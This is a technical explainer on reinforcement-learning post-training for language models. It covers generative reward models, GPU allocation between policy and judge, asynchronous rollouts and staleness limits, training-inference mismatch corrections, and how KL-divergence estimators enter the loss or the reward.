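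A generative reward model has to write its judgment token by token, as the policy does, but it can grade open-ended work that has no known answer and explain its reasoning. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5 and Kimi-K3 among the models whose developers have used one. In the paper's experiments, the policy could write up to 15,000 tokens per response and the reward model up to 20,000.

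To see when scoring limits a run, suppose that 12 GPUs generate rollouts of 4,000 tokens and 4 GPUs score them. Each GPU can either write 2,000 tokens per second or read 20,000, in total across all the responses it is processing, so the policy produces 6 rollouts per second. The reward model takes 0.2 GPU-seconds to read a rollout, and a generative reward model takes another 0.5 for every 1,000 tokens it writes.

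| Reward model | GPU-seconds per score | Scores per second on 4 GPUs | Rollouts per second for the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 0.2 | 20 | 6 |
| Generative, 500 tokens | 0.45 | 8.9 | 6 |
| Generative, 1,000 tokens | 0.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Generative, 4,000 tokens | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Scoring becomes the bottleneck once judgments exceed about 930 tokens. At 4,000 tokens, the policy's GPUs are idle more than two thirds of the time. Moving four of them to scoring would double the throughput, to 3.6 rollouts per second. The best split of GPUs depends on how many tokens each model generates, which changes during training.

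These averages leave out the slowest responses. A GPU that generates 2,000 tokens per second in total may generate only 50 per second for any single response. At that speed, a rollout of 15,000 tokens takes 5 minutes, and a judgment of 20,000 tokens takes almost 7 more. A synchronous step can't finish until the last judgment arrives, even if nearly all the GPUs are idle.

A mixture-of-experts model can reduce the judge's load because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. It needs memory for all of them but does roughly the arithmetic of a much smaller model. Zhao and colleagues tested a 30B judge, with about 3B parameters active per token, alongside 7B and 32B policies, and a 122B judge with 10B active alongside a 72B policy. They used these configurations to test speed, not to recommend sizes.

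### Moving GPUs between generation and scoring

The Chinese company Tencent built two closely related systems for this problem, which Wu, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Core*, and Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *WeChat-YATT*, describe. Both are meant for runs with dynamic sampling, which discards prompts whose responses all succeed or all fail and generates new ones. If the policy and the judge take turns on the same GPUs, every extra round means swapping both models. Swapping a 32B model takes 30 to 60 seconds in G-Core, and 20 seconds in WeChat-YATT with the SGLang engine. The two systems avoid these swaps as follows:

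1. They divide the GPUs between the policy and the judge, using a rough rule such as each model's number of active parameters.
2. Both models stay loaded while the policy generates and the judge scores. In WeChat-YATT, the policy's engine sends each small batch to the judge as soon as it is ready, and keeps generating.
3. If too few prompts survive the filter, the policy starts another round immediately.
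4. Once the batch is complete, both models leave GPU memory, and all the GPUs compute log-probabilities and train the policy.
5. The system monitors how busy each group of GPUs is and gradually moves GPUs from the less busy model to the busier one.

The training step remains synchronous. WeChat-YATT chooses the GPU split by ternary search, which works because the time needed first falls and then rises as the policy gets more GPUs. With 16 GPUs, it might try giving the policy 5 and then 10. If 10 is slower, the best number must be below 10, so it tries two new points in that range. It repeats the search at regular intervals because responses tend to get longer during training.

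The largest published gains come from having the policy and the judge take turns on all the GPUs, rather than from moving GPUs between them. In WeChat-YATT's comparison with verl, which kept separate GPUs for the judge, this cut training time by 59.2% with a 3B policy and a 1.5B judge on 16 GPUs. The reduction was only 20.0% with a 1.5B policy and a 72B judge on 32 GPUs, because scoring took up most of the time and swapping the large judge slowed training.

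In a separate test with the smaller judge, Wu and colleagues made the system resample 10% to 40% of the rollouts. Dividing the cluster cut the time for generation and scoring by 16.2% to 24.1% compared with taking turns. The percentage saved was highest at 10% resampling, though it should have grown with resampling if the main benefit were avoiding swaps. Much of the gain probably came from scoring responses while others were still being generated. Choosing the split by ternary search also beat fixing it in proportion to model size at every response length tested. *G-Core* describes the same approach but reports no measured speedups.

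Zhao and colleagues' PivotRL also moves GPUs to and from training, and can do so several times within a step. It keeps copies of both models in CPU memory, so a GPU can switch tasks in about 1 to 9 seconds. Before each move, it estimates how many more tokens the system would process over the next minute and subtracts those lost during the switch. On 128 GPUs, PivotRL processed 1.81 to 2.05 times as many tokens per second as colocated placement and 1.50 to 1.95 times as many as disaggregated placement. A much simpler rule splits the training GPUs evenly between generation and scoring whenever they would otherwise be idle. In two setups, this rule achieved 1.27 and 1.55 times the disaggregated throughput, compared with 1.61 and 1.95 times for PivotRL. About half of PivotRL's gain over disaggregated placement in those setups therefore came just from using idle training GPUs.

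### Combining rewards and handling bad scores

Zhao and colleagues added the judge's score to a reward for a correct final answer. Adding the two makes sense only if their scales are compatible. If a correct answer earns 1 point but style scores typically vary by 3 points, the policy gains more from improving style than from answering correctly. A common remedy is to divide each reward by its standard deviation on a fixed set of responses, then choose the weights.

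GRPO's normalization doesn't solve this problem because it acts on the total reward. It can also exaggerate small differences. Four responses with scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 get the same advantages as four with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the KL penalty is a separate term with a fixed β, then relative to the original scores, the first group is trained as though its β were 100 times smaller than the second group's. Noise in the reward model's scores can then move the policy as much as a real difference in quality.

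Normalization can even cancel a reward. When Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with GRPO, they added a bonus for giving the same correct verdict in both orders of a pair. The bonus doubled the reward of every correct verdict in a group, so dividing by the standard deviation removed it. The bonus appeared in the raw reward statistics but had practically no effect on training.

A response that reaches the length limit stops mid-sentence, and a scalar reward model trained mostly on complete responses may score it badly or unpredictably. A judge can also reach its length limit before giving a verdict. Raychev and colleagues had the judge compare each pair in both orders and counted an unreadable verdict as zero, so a pair with only one readable verdict could still enter training.

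Giving failed judgments a score of 0 can bias training. If normal scores average −2, a 0 rewards the policy for responses that the judge can't process, and if they average 5, it penalizes those responses. Dropping these rollouts avoids both effects, but it shifts the training data toward short responses if long ones fail most often.

Requests to the judge sometimes fail. G-Core and WeChat-YATT give every request a unique ID and store the result until the caller has received it, so a repeated request doesn't produce a second score. If a request returns something unexpected, the controller ends the whole job. The systems also stop and restart a job that is progressing too slowly. Stopping the job is simple and keeps invented scores out of training, but it loses all work since the last checkpoint. WeChat-YATT reduces the lost work by saving checkpoints often in the background.

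Replacing the reward model during a project changes the meaning of every score. The new scores may have a different average and spread, so the old β may no longer be suitable, and a critic trained on the old scores will make wrong predictions at first. A team can reduce the problem by scoring the same responses with both models and rescaling the new scores to match the old ones. Even then, a higher score under the new model doesn't show that the policy has improved.

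### Why retrain the reward model between rounds?

Despite these difficulties, teams replace the reward model because the policy's responses change. *Llama 2* describes weekly batches of human comparisons and five successive versions of the chat model. Before each new round of tuning, Meta collected comparisons of responses from the latest versions, since a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on responses unlike its training data. Fresh comparisons also let people mark down responses that the old reward model had overrated. Meta kept the earlier comparisons and public datasets in the training data, partly to make the reward model harder to exploit.

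Ouyang and colleagues describe the same cycle, in which comparisons of the best current policy's outputs train a new reward model, which then trains a new policy.

In the first round, the policy's KL distance from the reference roughly measures how far its text is from the reward model's training data, and so how reliable the reward model is likely to be. This no longer holds after the reward model is retrained on samples from a later policy. The policy can then be far from the original reference but still produce text that is common in the new training data.

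Suppose the original model gives a certain kind of response 1% of the time, the policy after round one gives it 20% of the time, and the policy after round two gives it 80% of the time. The round-two policy's divergence is about 3.19 nats from the original model but only 0.83 nats from the round-one policy. For a reward model retrained on the round-one policy's samples, the second number is more relevant, since a fifth of those samples were of this kind.

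The KL distances for separate rounds don't add up to the total distance. Round one moved the policy by 0.43 nats and round two by 0.83, which sums to 1.26, but the total was 3.19. A team that changes the reference model each round can therefore report a small distance every time while the policy moves much further from where it began. A KL limit that is safe for the first reward model may not be safe for the next, even when the reference model stays the same.

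## What changes when generation and training run at the same time?

In a synchronous run, the trainer can't start until the last rollout in the batch has finished, so one very long response can leave a whole cluster waiting. An asynchronous system keeps starting new rollouts and trains on whichever ones have finished. This keeps the GPUs busy, but the trainer trains on text that older versions of the policy generated. Asynchronous systems therefore need limits on how old a rollout may be, and corrections for the difference between the current policy and the behavior policy that generated the rollout.

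### Why long rollouts leave GPUs idle

In *DORA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the 99th-percentile response was more than ten times as long as the median, both on a public set of math problems and in a production workload. Extra GPUs do little to shorten the wait for the longest responses, because the policy generates each response one token at a time.

Suppose a cluster generates 64 rollouts in parallel, each at 50 tokens per second. If 63 of them have 2,000 tokens and one has 20,000, the short ones finish after 40 seconds and the long one after 400. The cluster could have generated 1.28 million tokens in that time but generates only 146,000, or about 11%.

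A simple way to avoid waiting for slow rollouts is to start more than the batch needs and discard those still running when the batch is full. But long responses are often attempts at the hardest problems, so the policy would lose some of its most useful training data. GRPO's group averages would also come mostly from short attempts.

### Buffers and staleness limits in Miles

*Miles v0.1* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system that avoids this waste by running generation and training on separate GPUs. The inference engines stop generating only to install new weights. Finished rollouts go into a buffer, and the trainer takes a batch whenever it is ready for one.

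Miles stores rollouts in groups that share a prompt because GRPO compares the rollouts within each group. By default, each rollout frees its slot as soon as it finishes, and Miles starts a new group once enough slots are free. If Miles freed slots only when a whole group finished, one slow rollout would keep all its group's slots occupied.

The buffer has a fixed capacity. If it is always empty, the trainer is waiting for data and the run needs more generation GPUs. If it is always full, the trainer is the bottleneck, and the groups in the buffer get older with every update.

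Miles defines a group's staleness as the trainer's current weight version minus the oldest version that generated any part of the group. Suppose the trainer is at version 12, and a group has seven rollouts from versions 10 and 11 and one long rollout that began under version 8. The group's staleness is 4, so with a limit of 3, Miles drops all eight rollouts, even though most of their tokens are recent.

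Miles can drop a group for three reasons:

- **Generation gave up.** For example, an agent took too long to complete its task. Miles checks this when the group arrives, and either retries the prompt or discards it.
- **A filter rejected the group.** Usually every attempt earned the same reward. Miles also checks this on arrival, and always discards the prompt.
- **The group is too stale.** Miles checks this when the trainer collects the group, because groups keep aging in the buffer. It can retry or discard the prompt.

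*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the staleness that builds up during generation from the staleness that builds up while a finished rollout waits in the buffer. A smaller buffer reduces only the waiting. In the main test of Miles, up to 128 rollouts were in progress at once and each update used 64. If all 128 slots were full and Miles dropped nothing, the average rollout spent about two training steps in generation before it reached the buffer.

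Chikhi, Zuin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the total lag, in training steps, as

lag ≈ batches already in the queue + (time to save, convert and load weights + generation time) / time per training step.

In one asynchronous run, the queue was almost empty but the lag was still about 3.3 steps. Over 30 training steps on a maze task, the policy learned about as well as in a synchronous run. This is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence about runs of thousands of steps, in which small errors have much longer to build up.

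A single batch can also mix samples of different staleness. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of an update at version 8 that uses groups from versions 5 and 7. The number of versions is only a rough guide to how much the policy has changed, because one update with a high learning rate can change it more than several with a low one. A staleness limit that is safe in one run may thus be too loose in another. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) therefore studies stability as a function of both staleness and learning rate, in runs that had a KL penalty but no correction for staleness.

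### What happens to unfinished rollouts?

New weights usually arrive while the engines are partway through many rollouts. Miles can abort the rollouts, leave them in place while the weights change, or retract them, which rolls them back and then resumes them under the new weights. Retraction is the default. Aborting wastes the most work on the longest rollouts, and Miles doesn't allow it when its session server is recording a multi-turn episode, because the server would lose the episode's token history.

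A rollout that continues after an update contains text from more than one version of the policy, and its KV cache was computed with the old weights. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes recomputing this cache under the new weights before generation resumes. This requires a forward pass over everything the policy has written so far, which takes a lot of compute for long rollouts.

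DeepSeek instead keeps the old cache and continues generating from it (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). This saves the extra forward pass, but the model then computes the next token using both the new weights and intermediate results from the old ones, so the token's distribution matches no single version of the policy. The trainer processes the whole rollout with one set of weights, so it can't reproduce that distribution exactly.

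DeepSeek's system also shows that asynchronous training doesn't require separate GPUs. Miles doesn't allow asynchronous training if generation and training share GPUs, but DeepSeek has them take turns on the same devices. Once enough rollouts have finished, the system stops the others at the next token, saves their state and trains the policy. The unfinished rollouts then continue under the new weights. Generation and training never run at the same time, but training no longer has to wait for the slowest rollout, and the GPUs don't have to be divided between the two stages. DeepSeek uses this method for nearly all its reinforcement learning. It reports a substantial gain in rollout efficiency but gives no figures.

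DeepSeek tried three rules for starting new rollouts. Adding a full batch after every training step made the training metrics oscillate severely. Starting a new prompt only when a whole group had finished left the system waiting for slow rollouts. DeepSeek kept the third rule, which starts a new prompt as soon as enough rollouts from any groups have finished to make room for a new group. This rule is essentially the default in Miles.

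Asynchronous runs are also biased toward short responses at the start, because these finish first and fill the first batches. DeepSeek can discard some of the early short responses and limit how many rollouts each dataset has in progress. Upstage fills a buffer with several batches' worth of rollouts before the first update. It then sorts the buffer by length and draws from every part of the length range, taking the stalest rollouts in each part first.

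Both companies can mask stale tokens, excluding them from the update while keeping the rest of the rollout. Upstage requires a minimum share of tokens to be fresh. If the first 2,000 tokens of a 10,000-token rollout are too old, a system with a 70% minimum can still train on the other 8,000. Under Miles's rule, the run would lose the whole group because of those 2,000 tokens.

### How DORA keeps one policy version per rollout

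DORA, a system from the Chinese company Meituan, generates each rollout with a single version of the weights. Some engines keep the old weights until their rollouts finish, while others start new rollouts with the latest weights. As the old rollouts finish, DORA gathers the remaining ones onto fewer engines and updates the engines this frees. It can move a rollout's KV cache with the rollout because the cache remains valid on any engine with the same weights.

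A setting, K, limits how many policy versions are in use at once and how stale the training data can get. With K = 3, the engines might hold versions 5, 6 and 7. They can't add version 8 until every rollout from version 5 has finished and gone to training. An extremely long rollout can still hold up the system, but it has several training steps to finish.

On 128 GPUs, Hu and colleagues trained a 32B model with 2.12 times the throughput of synchronous training, but only 1.11 times that of a method that resumes unfinished rollouts under new weights. In production, with about 4,000 accelerators and a model of roughly 500B parameters, generation was 3.6 times faster than in their synchronous system on math and tool use, and up to 6.2 times faster on agent tasks. Moving GPUs between versions was essential, because without it generation with the large model took 2.3 times as long as in the synchronous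 system.

Over 100 training steps, DORA's rewards stayed close to those of synchronous training, while the method that mixed versions ended with lower rewards at the same K. This favors keeping one version per rollout, but it is weak evidence against mixing versions in general. The comparison covers one model and one implementation, and DeepSeek and Upstage both mix versions when training large models.

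### Moving the new weights

Whichever rule a system uses for old rollouts, it has to send new weights to the inference engines regularly. Most transfer methods pause generation, so slow transfers waste GPU time. Transferring less often means fewer pauses but staler rollouts.

Miles normally broadcasts the same weights to every generation GPU, including parts that some of them don't need. With its peer-to-peer method, many training GPUs send weights at once, and each writes only the parts that its assigned generation GPUs need, directly into their memory. Before sending, Miles uses a copy of the inference model in CPU memory to arrange the weights in the right layout.

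Chen and colleagues measured both methods on H100 clusters with equal numbers of machines for training and generation:

| Model | Machines for each stage | Broadcast | Peer-to-peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30B | 2 | 2.67 s | 2.16 s |
| GLM-5, 744B | 16 | 58.30 s | 8.48 s |
| Kimi K2, 1T | 32 | 53.28 s | 7.23 s |

Peer-to-peer transfer was about seven times as fast as broadcast for the two large models. Training GLM-5.2, another 744B model, took a median of 263 seconds per step on newer GPUs. A 58-second pause would be 22% of such a step, while an 8.5-second pause would be 3%. The advantage comes from having many machines send at once. On a single machine, peer-to-peer transfer was up to 70% slower than broadcast, because rearranging the weights took time and there was no extra network capacity.

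Miles can also write only the changed bytes to shared storage. Each generation machine updates its own copy of the checkpoint while its engines keep running, so generation pauses only while the engines load the updated checkpoint. This is useful when the training and generation GPUs have no fast connection between them.

### The same weights can give different probabilities

Even if new weights reached the inference engine instantly, its output would still not exactly match the training engine's. The two engines use different numerical routines and process tokens in different batches. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. These small differences accumulate through the model's layers and change its token probabilities.

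*How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) measures the KL divergence of the inference engine's distribution from the trainer's. With the standard vLLM engine at 16-bit precision, the divergence was 0.0008 nats per token, or about 0.8 nats over a 1,000-token response. This mismatch would exist even before the first update and is unrelated to drift from the reference model.

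Mixture-of-experts models have an additional problem, since a small difference between the inference engine and the trainer can change which experts process a token. For example, the inference engine might use experts 2 and 7, while the trainer uses 2 and 8. The update then changes expert 8, which wasn't used to generate the token, instead of expert 7. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) identifies these routing differences as the main source of instability from engine mismatch in such models. The remedy is to record which experts the inference engine used and use the same ones in the trainer. For a rollout of 32,000 tokens in a model with 60 layers and 8 experts per token, the record is about 60 MB.

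*GLM-5* (2026) reports a similar problem in the model's attention, which selects 2,048 earlier entries for each token. Recording all these choices would take too much storage, so the developers used a selection routine that always gives the same result for the same input. With faster routines that didn't guarantee this, performance fell drastically after a few steps.

Generating at lower precision than training can widen the gap between the two engines' probabilities. In their GLM-5.2 run, Chen and colleagues generated with 8-bit weights but trained with 16-bit ones. The average divergence was 0.0369, far above the 0.0008 for standard vLLM, though the two teams may not have used the same measure. The GLM-5.2 figure also includes the effect of stale weights. The divergence ended the 100-step run close to where it started.

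Miles can remove the numerical mismatch by making both engines use matching routines, but this slows generation and works only for two small Qwen3 models. In a test with the 4B model, rewards were about the same with and without exact agreement. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* shows that small numerical differences can make training collapse even when no rollout is stale, so the 4B result doesn't establish that the mismatch is harmless for other models.

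### Correcting for the policy that wrote the text

Most systems accept some mismatch and correct for it in the update. The importance ratio is π/μ, where π is a token's probability under the policy being trained and μ is its probability under the inference engine that sampled it. If μ is half of π, the ratio is 2, and the token should count twice.

Multiplying the ratios of all the tokens gives a correction for the whole response, but the result can be extremely noisy. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000. Most systems therefore weight each token by its own ratio. This is more stable but leaves some bias, because a token's ratio doesn't correct for how likely the text before it was (*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*). Both methods need the exact probabilities the engine used during sampling, so the engine has to return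 them with the text (*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, 2026).

Single tokens can still have very large ratios. Truncated importance sampling limits a token's weight. With Miles's default limit, it is

weight = min(π/μ, 2).

Miles's alternative, called clip-or-pop, removes the token instead:

weight = π/μ if the ratio is at most 2, and 0 otherwise.

IcePop, which the GLM-5 team used for reasoning tasks, also removes tokens with very low ratios:

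weight = π_old/μ if this ratio is between 0.5 and 2, and 0 otherwise.

Here π_old is the training engine's probability under the weights that generated the rollout, so IcePop's ratio measures only the mismatch between the training and inference engines. A separate PPO clip limits the change from π_old to π, and *QaRL* (2026) explains that the two corrections serve different purposes. *GLM-5* writes IcePop's upper limit as β, but this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient, and *GLM-5* removes the KL penalty from this objective.

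The GLM-5 team simplified the method for asynchronous agent training. The engine's weights could change several times during a rollout, so calculating π_old would have meant keeping many old checkpoints. The team instead used π/μ directly and removed any token whose ratio was too far from 1 in either direction. Upstage adopted the same rule. Unlike PPO's clip, this rule has the drawback of also removing updates that would bring π back toward μ.

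*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proposes divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), which evaluates a token by the absolute change in its probability. The underlying measure is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions over all possible tokens. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) shows that total variation equals half the average of |π/μ − 1| over tokens sampled from μ. PPO's clip therefore in effect estimates total variation from a single token, which can be very misleading when that token is rare.

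The simplest version of DPPO compares the sampled token with all other tokens taken together, which gives

D = |π − μ|.

DPPO, as described in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026), removes a token only if D exceeds a threshold δ and the update would push π further from μ. It weights all other tokens by π/μ. D can't exceed the true total variation, but it can miss changes among the tokens the policy didn't choose. A more detailed version also tracks the most probable tokens.

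This example compares the methods on a rare token and a common one. It uses a DPPO threshold of δ = 0.1 and assumes that the rollout is fresh and the trainer hasn't taken any gradient steps yet, so π equals π_old.

| | Rare token | Common token |
|---|---|---|
| Probability when sampled, μ | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Probability in the trainer, π | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Ratio | 3 | 0.67 |
| Weight with truncated importance sampling | 2 | 0.67 |
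| Weight with clip-or-pop | 0 | 0.67 |
| Weight with IcePop | 0 | 0.67 |
| Absolute difference, D | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Weight with DPPO, positive advantage | 3 | 0.67 |
| Weight with DPPO, negative advantage | 3 | 0 |

Ratio-based methods restrict the rare token, whose probability has changed by only two percentage points, but not the common token, whose probability has fallen by thirty. DPPO does not restrict the rare token, but it removes the common token if its advantage is negative, because the update would lower that token's probability further.

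*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* reports that DPPO trained stably and kept the mismatch low in its experiments. Methods that used importance weights without limiting how far the policy could move had growing mismatch and eventually collapsed. This suggests that correcting for old data isn't enough unless the run also limits the size of its updates. The GLM-5 team reports that its simplified rule was more stable than IcePop, but didn't compare it with DPPO.

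All these methods apply the same limits to fresh and stale tokens. *Stale but Stable* (2026) proposes tightening the limit for the tokens with the most extreme ratios in each batch, because it treats extreme ratios as a sign of staleness. The normal limit still applies to other tokens and to updates that move the policy back toward the behavior policy.

None of these corrections limits how far the policy drifts from the reference model, because the behavior policy is also updated with each new set of weights. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.5 in both the inference engine and the trainer, but only 0.001 under the reference model. Its importance ratio is 1 and D is 0, so no method corrects it. Its log-ratio to the reference model is log 500, or about 6.2, and only a KL penalty against the reference model acts on that gap.

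### When does the reference model run?

The reference model can score a rollout as soon as the text is complete. Its weights are frozen, so the log-probabilities stay valid however long the rollout waits for training, unless the reference is reset.

DORA computes the reference log-probabilities after the trainer takes a batch from the queue and before the update. Chikhi and colleagues also compute rewards and log-probabilities on the training GPUs at this point. Waiting until then avoids scoring rollouts that the system later drops, but it lengthens each training step.

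The reference model could instead score rollouts while generation continues. Miles supports this for the frozen teacher model in distillation, where a policy learns to match a stronger model. Like a reference model, the teacher supplies log-probabilities for text that the policy wrote. It can run on a separate server that scores each rollout as it finishes, or in the trainer during the training step. A separate server keeps this work off the training GPUs but needs GPUs of its own, and it will score some rollouts that become too stale to use. If the server and the trainer use different engines, the mismatch also affects the KL penalty, because the log-ratio won't be exactly zero even when the policy and the reference model have identical weights.

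An asynchronous run also has several policy probabilities to compare with the reference model's, and each gives a different log-ratio. For the token in the earlier example, the log-ratio is 1.39 using the inference engine's probability, 1.48 using the training engine's probability with the same weights, and 1.61 after a few gradient steps.

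## How is the KL divergence estimated and put into the update?

The KL divergence in the RLHF objective is an average over every response the policy could give, but a training run samples only a few of them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible responses of just ten tokens. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) points out that the exact sum has infinitely many terms, because a language model can in principle produce strings of any length. Every implementation therefore estimates the divergence from sampled responses and then turns the estimate into a gradient, and several popular implementations do this second step incorrectly.

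The KL divergence is easier to estimate because it splits into per-token terms. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. The divergence for whole responses is the expected sum of the divergences between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in a response.

### Three estimators

For a token sampled from the policy, let r be the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. (In this section r is this ratio, not the reward.) Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three estimators:

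k1 = −log r

k2 = (log r)² / 2

k3 = r − 1 − log r.

The first, k1, is the log-ratio from the definition, so its average over the policy's samples is exactly the KL divergence. It is noisy because it is negative whenever the reference model gives the sampled token a higher probability than the policy does, while the divergence is never negative. k2 is never negative either, but its average differs slightly from the KL divergence.

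k3 adds r − 1 to k1. The average of r over the policy's samples is 1, because weighting each r by the policy's probability leaves just the reference probabilities, which sum to 1. So the extra term changes nothing on average. But it is negative when k1 is positive and positive when k1 is negative, so it cancels some of the noise. k3 is also never negative, since log r never exceeds r − 1.

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens. The policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the reference model gives them 0.4 and 0.6.

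| | First token | Second token | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1 |
| k1 | 0.223 | −0.182 | 0.0204 |
| k2 | 0.0249 | 0.0166 | 0.0208 |
| k3 | 0.0231 | 0.0177 | 0.0204 |

The true KL divergence is about 0.0204 nats. A single-sample k1 estimate is off by about ten times that value, while a single-sample k3 estimate is off by 13%.

The advantage of k3 disappears when the distributions are far apart. Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of bell curves with the same width and different centers. The first two rows below are Schulman's results, and the last two apply the same formulas to curves that are further apart. Noise is the standard deviation of a single-sample estimate divided by the true divergence.

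| True KL (nats) | Noise of k1 | Noise of k2 | Noise of k3 | Bias of k2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 20 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.73 | 1.7 | 25% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 20 | 225% |

In this example, k3 becomes noisier than k1 at about 0.63 nats. Amini and colleagues show that k3 is not guaranteed to be less noisy in general, and that its variance can be unbounded. In an RLHF run, the policy drifts much less than 0.63 nats on the average token, but it drifts a lot on a few tokens. If a sampled token has a probability of 0.001 under the policy and 0.5 under the reference model, k1 is −6.2 and k3 is about 493. The coding company Cursor chose k1 for this reason, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

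Amini and colleagues propose a fourth estimator, which computes the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position in a sampled response. This requires summing over the vocabulary but not over all possible responses. In the two-token example, it returns 0.0204 whichever token the policy samples. The estimator is unbiased, and it is never noisier than k1 because its only remaining noise comes from the text sampled before each position. When the team trained GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews, policies trained with the corresponding gradient more often achieved the best available trade-offs between reward and KL.

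They say that this needs no extra computation, since both models produce the whole distribution anyway. That is reasonable if both distributions are on the same GPU. If the reference model runs elsewhere, it would have to send about 420 GB of probabilities for the batch of 1,024 rollouts described earlier, compared with 4 MB if it sent only the probabilities of the sampled tokens.

### In the reward or in the loss?

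PPO-style RLHF subtracts β · k1 from each token's reward, and the update treats the resulting rewards as fixed numbers.

The three-token response from the section on placement has a score of 2 and advantages of 0.95, 0.79 and 0.20 before any penalty. If β is 0.1 and the tokens' log-ratios are 0.5, −0.2 and 1.0, the token rewards become −0.05, 0.02 and 1.90. With the same critic predictions, the advantages fall to about 0.83, 0.72 and 0.10. The first token's advantage falls by 0.12, although its own penalty is only 0.05. The remaining 0.07 comes from the net penalty on the two later tokens.

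GRPO instead adds β · k3 to the loss at each token, separately from the advantage, and automatic differentiation software computes the gradient from the code for the loss. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) traces k1 to InstructGPT and k3 to DeepSeekMath. k3 is usually less noisy than k1, but Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that GRPO's choice follows principles for estimating a *value* and overlooks that a loss affects training only through its gradient.

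A GRPO run can also put the penalty in the reward. But if all the responses to a prompt are correct, their rewards differ only in the KL penalty, and dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies these tiny differences, as it magnifies noise in a reward model's scores. Cursor dropped the division to avoid this kind of distortion among equally correct responses.

### Why an unbiased estimate can give a biased gradient

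Changing the policy's weights affects the average of an estimator k in two ways. It changes the value of k for each response, and it changes how often the policy gives each response. By the product rule,

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k · ∇log π],

where E is the average over the policy's responses. Automatic differentiation takes the sampled tokens as given, so an estimator in the loss contributes only the first term. A reward only multiplies ∇log π, so an estimator in the reward contributes only the second. Either placement gives the right gradient only if the missing term happens to be zero.

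For k1, the first term is always zero. The reference model is frozen, so ∇k1 is just ∇log π, and its average is

Σ π · ∇log π = Σ π · (∇π / π) = Σ ∇π = ∇ Σ π = ∇1 = 0.

So k1 gives the whole KL gradient when it is in the reward. When it is in the loss, its gradient is zero on average, so it adds noise but no KL penalty, whatever β is.

When k3 is in the loss, the gradient at each sample is (1 − r) · ∇log π. The ∇log π part averages to zero, as before. The −r · ∇log π part averages to the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence in the opposite direction. All the regularization therefore comes from the r − 1 term in k3, which is there only to reduce noise. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that this effect is accidental, since multiplying r − 1 by any constant leaves the KL estimate unbiased but multiplies the average gradient by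 the same constant.

The gradient of k2 is log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π, the second term that is missing for k1. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) explains that k2 in the loss has the right gradient but the wrong value, and that the reverse is true of k1.

The remaining option, k3 in the reward, contributes the correct gradient *minus* the gradient of the opposite divergence, and the two nearly cancel when the policy is close to the reference model. The next table gives the average gradient for the first token's logit, the raw score that the model turns into a probability. The "close" column uses the two-token example above. In the "far" column, the policy gives the tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The policy overuses the first token in both cases, so the penalty should lower its logit, which corresponds to a positive number in the table.

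| Penalty | Close | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Correct gradient | 0.101 | 0.396 |
| k1 in the reward | 0.101 | 0.396 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.101 | 0.396 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.001 | −0.404 |

With k3 in the reward, the penalty has almost no effect when the policy is close to the reference model, and it pushes the policy further away when it is far. For example, the policy rarely chooses the second token, so r is 9 and k3 is large. The update therefore penalizes that token heavily and makes it even less likely, although it is the reference model's most likely token.

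k3 in the loss is almost right for a close policy, and for a far one it at least pushes the right way. But together with a reward it leads to a different optimum. Tang and Munos give this as

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (c − reward of y),

where c is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. Take the example from the first section, in which the reference model gives the better response a probability of 0.1. At β = 0.5, the intended optimum raises this to 0.45 and the k3 optimum to 0.59. At β = 0.1, the figures are 0.9996 and 0.91. The same β can therefore mean a looser or a tighter constraint, depending on the case.

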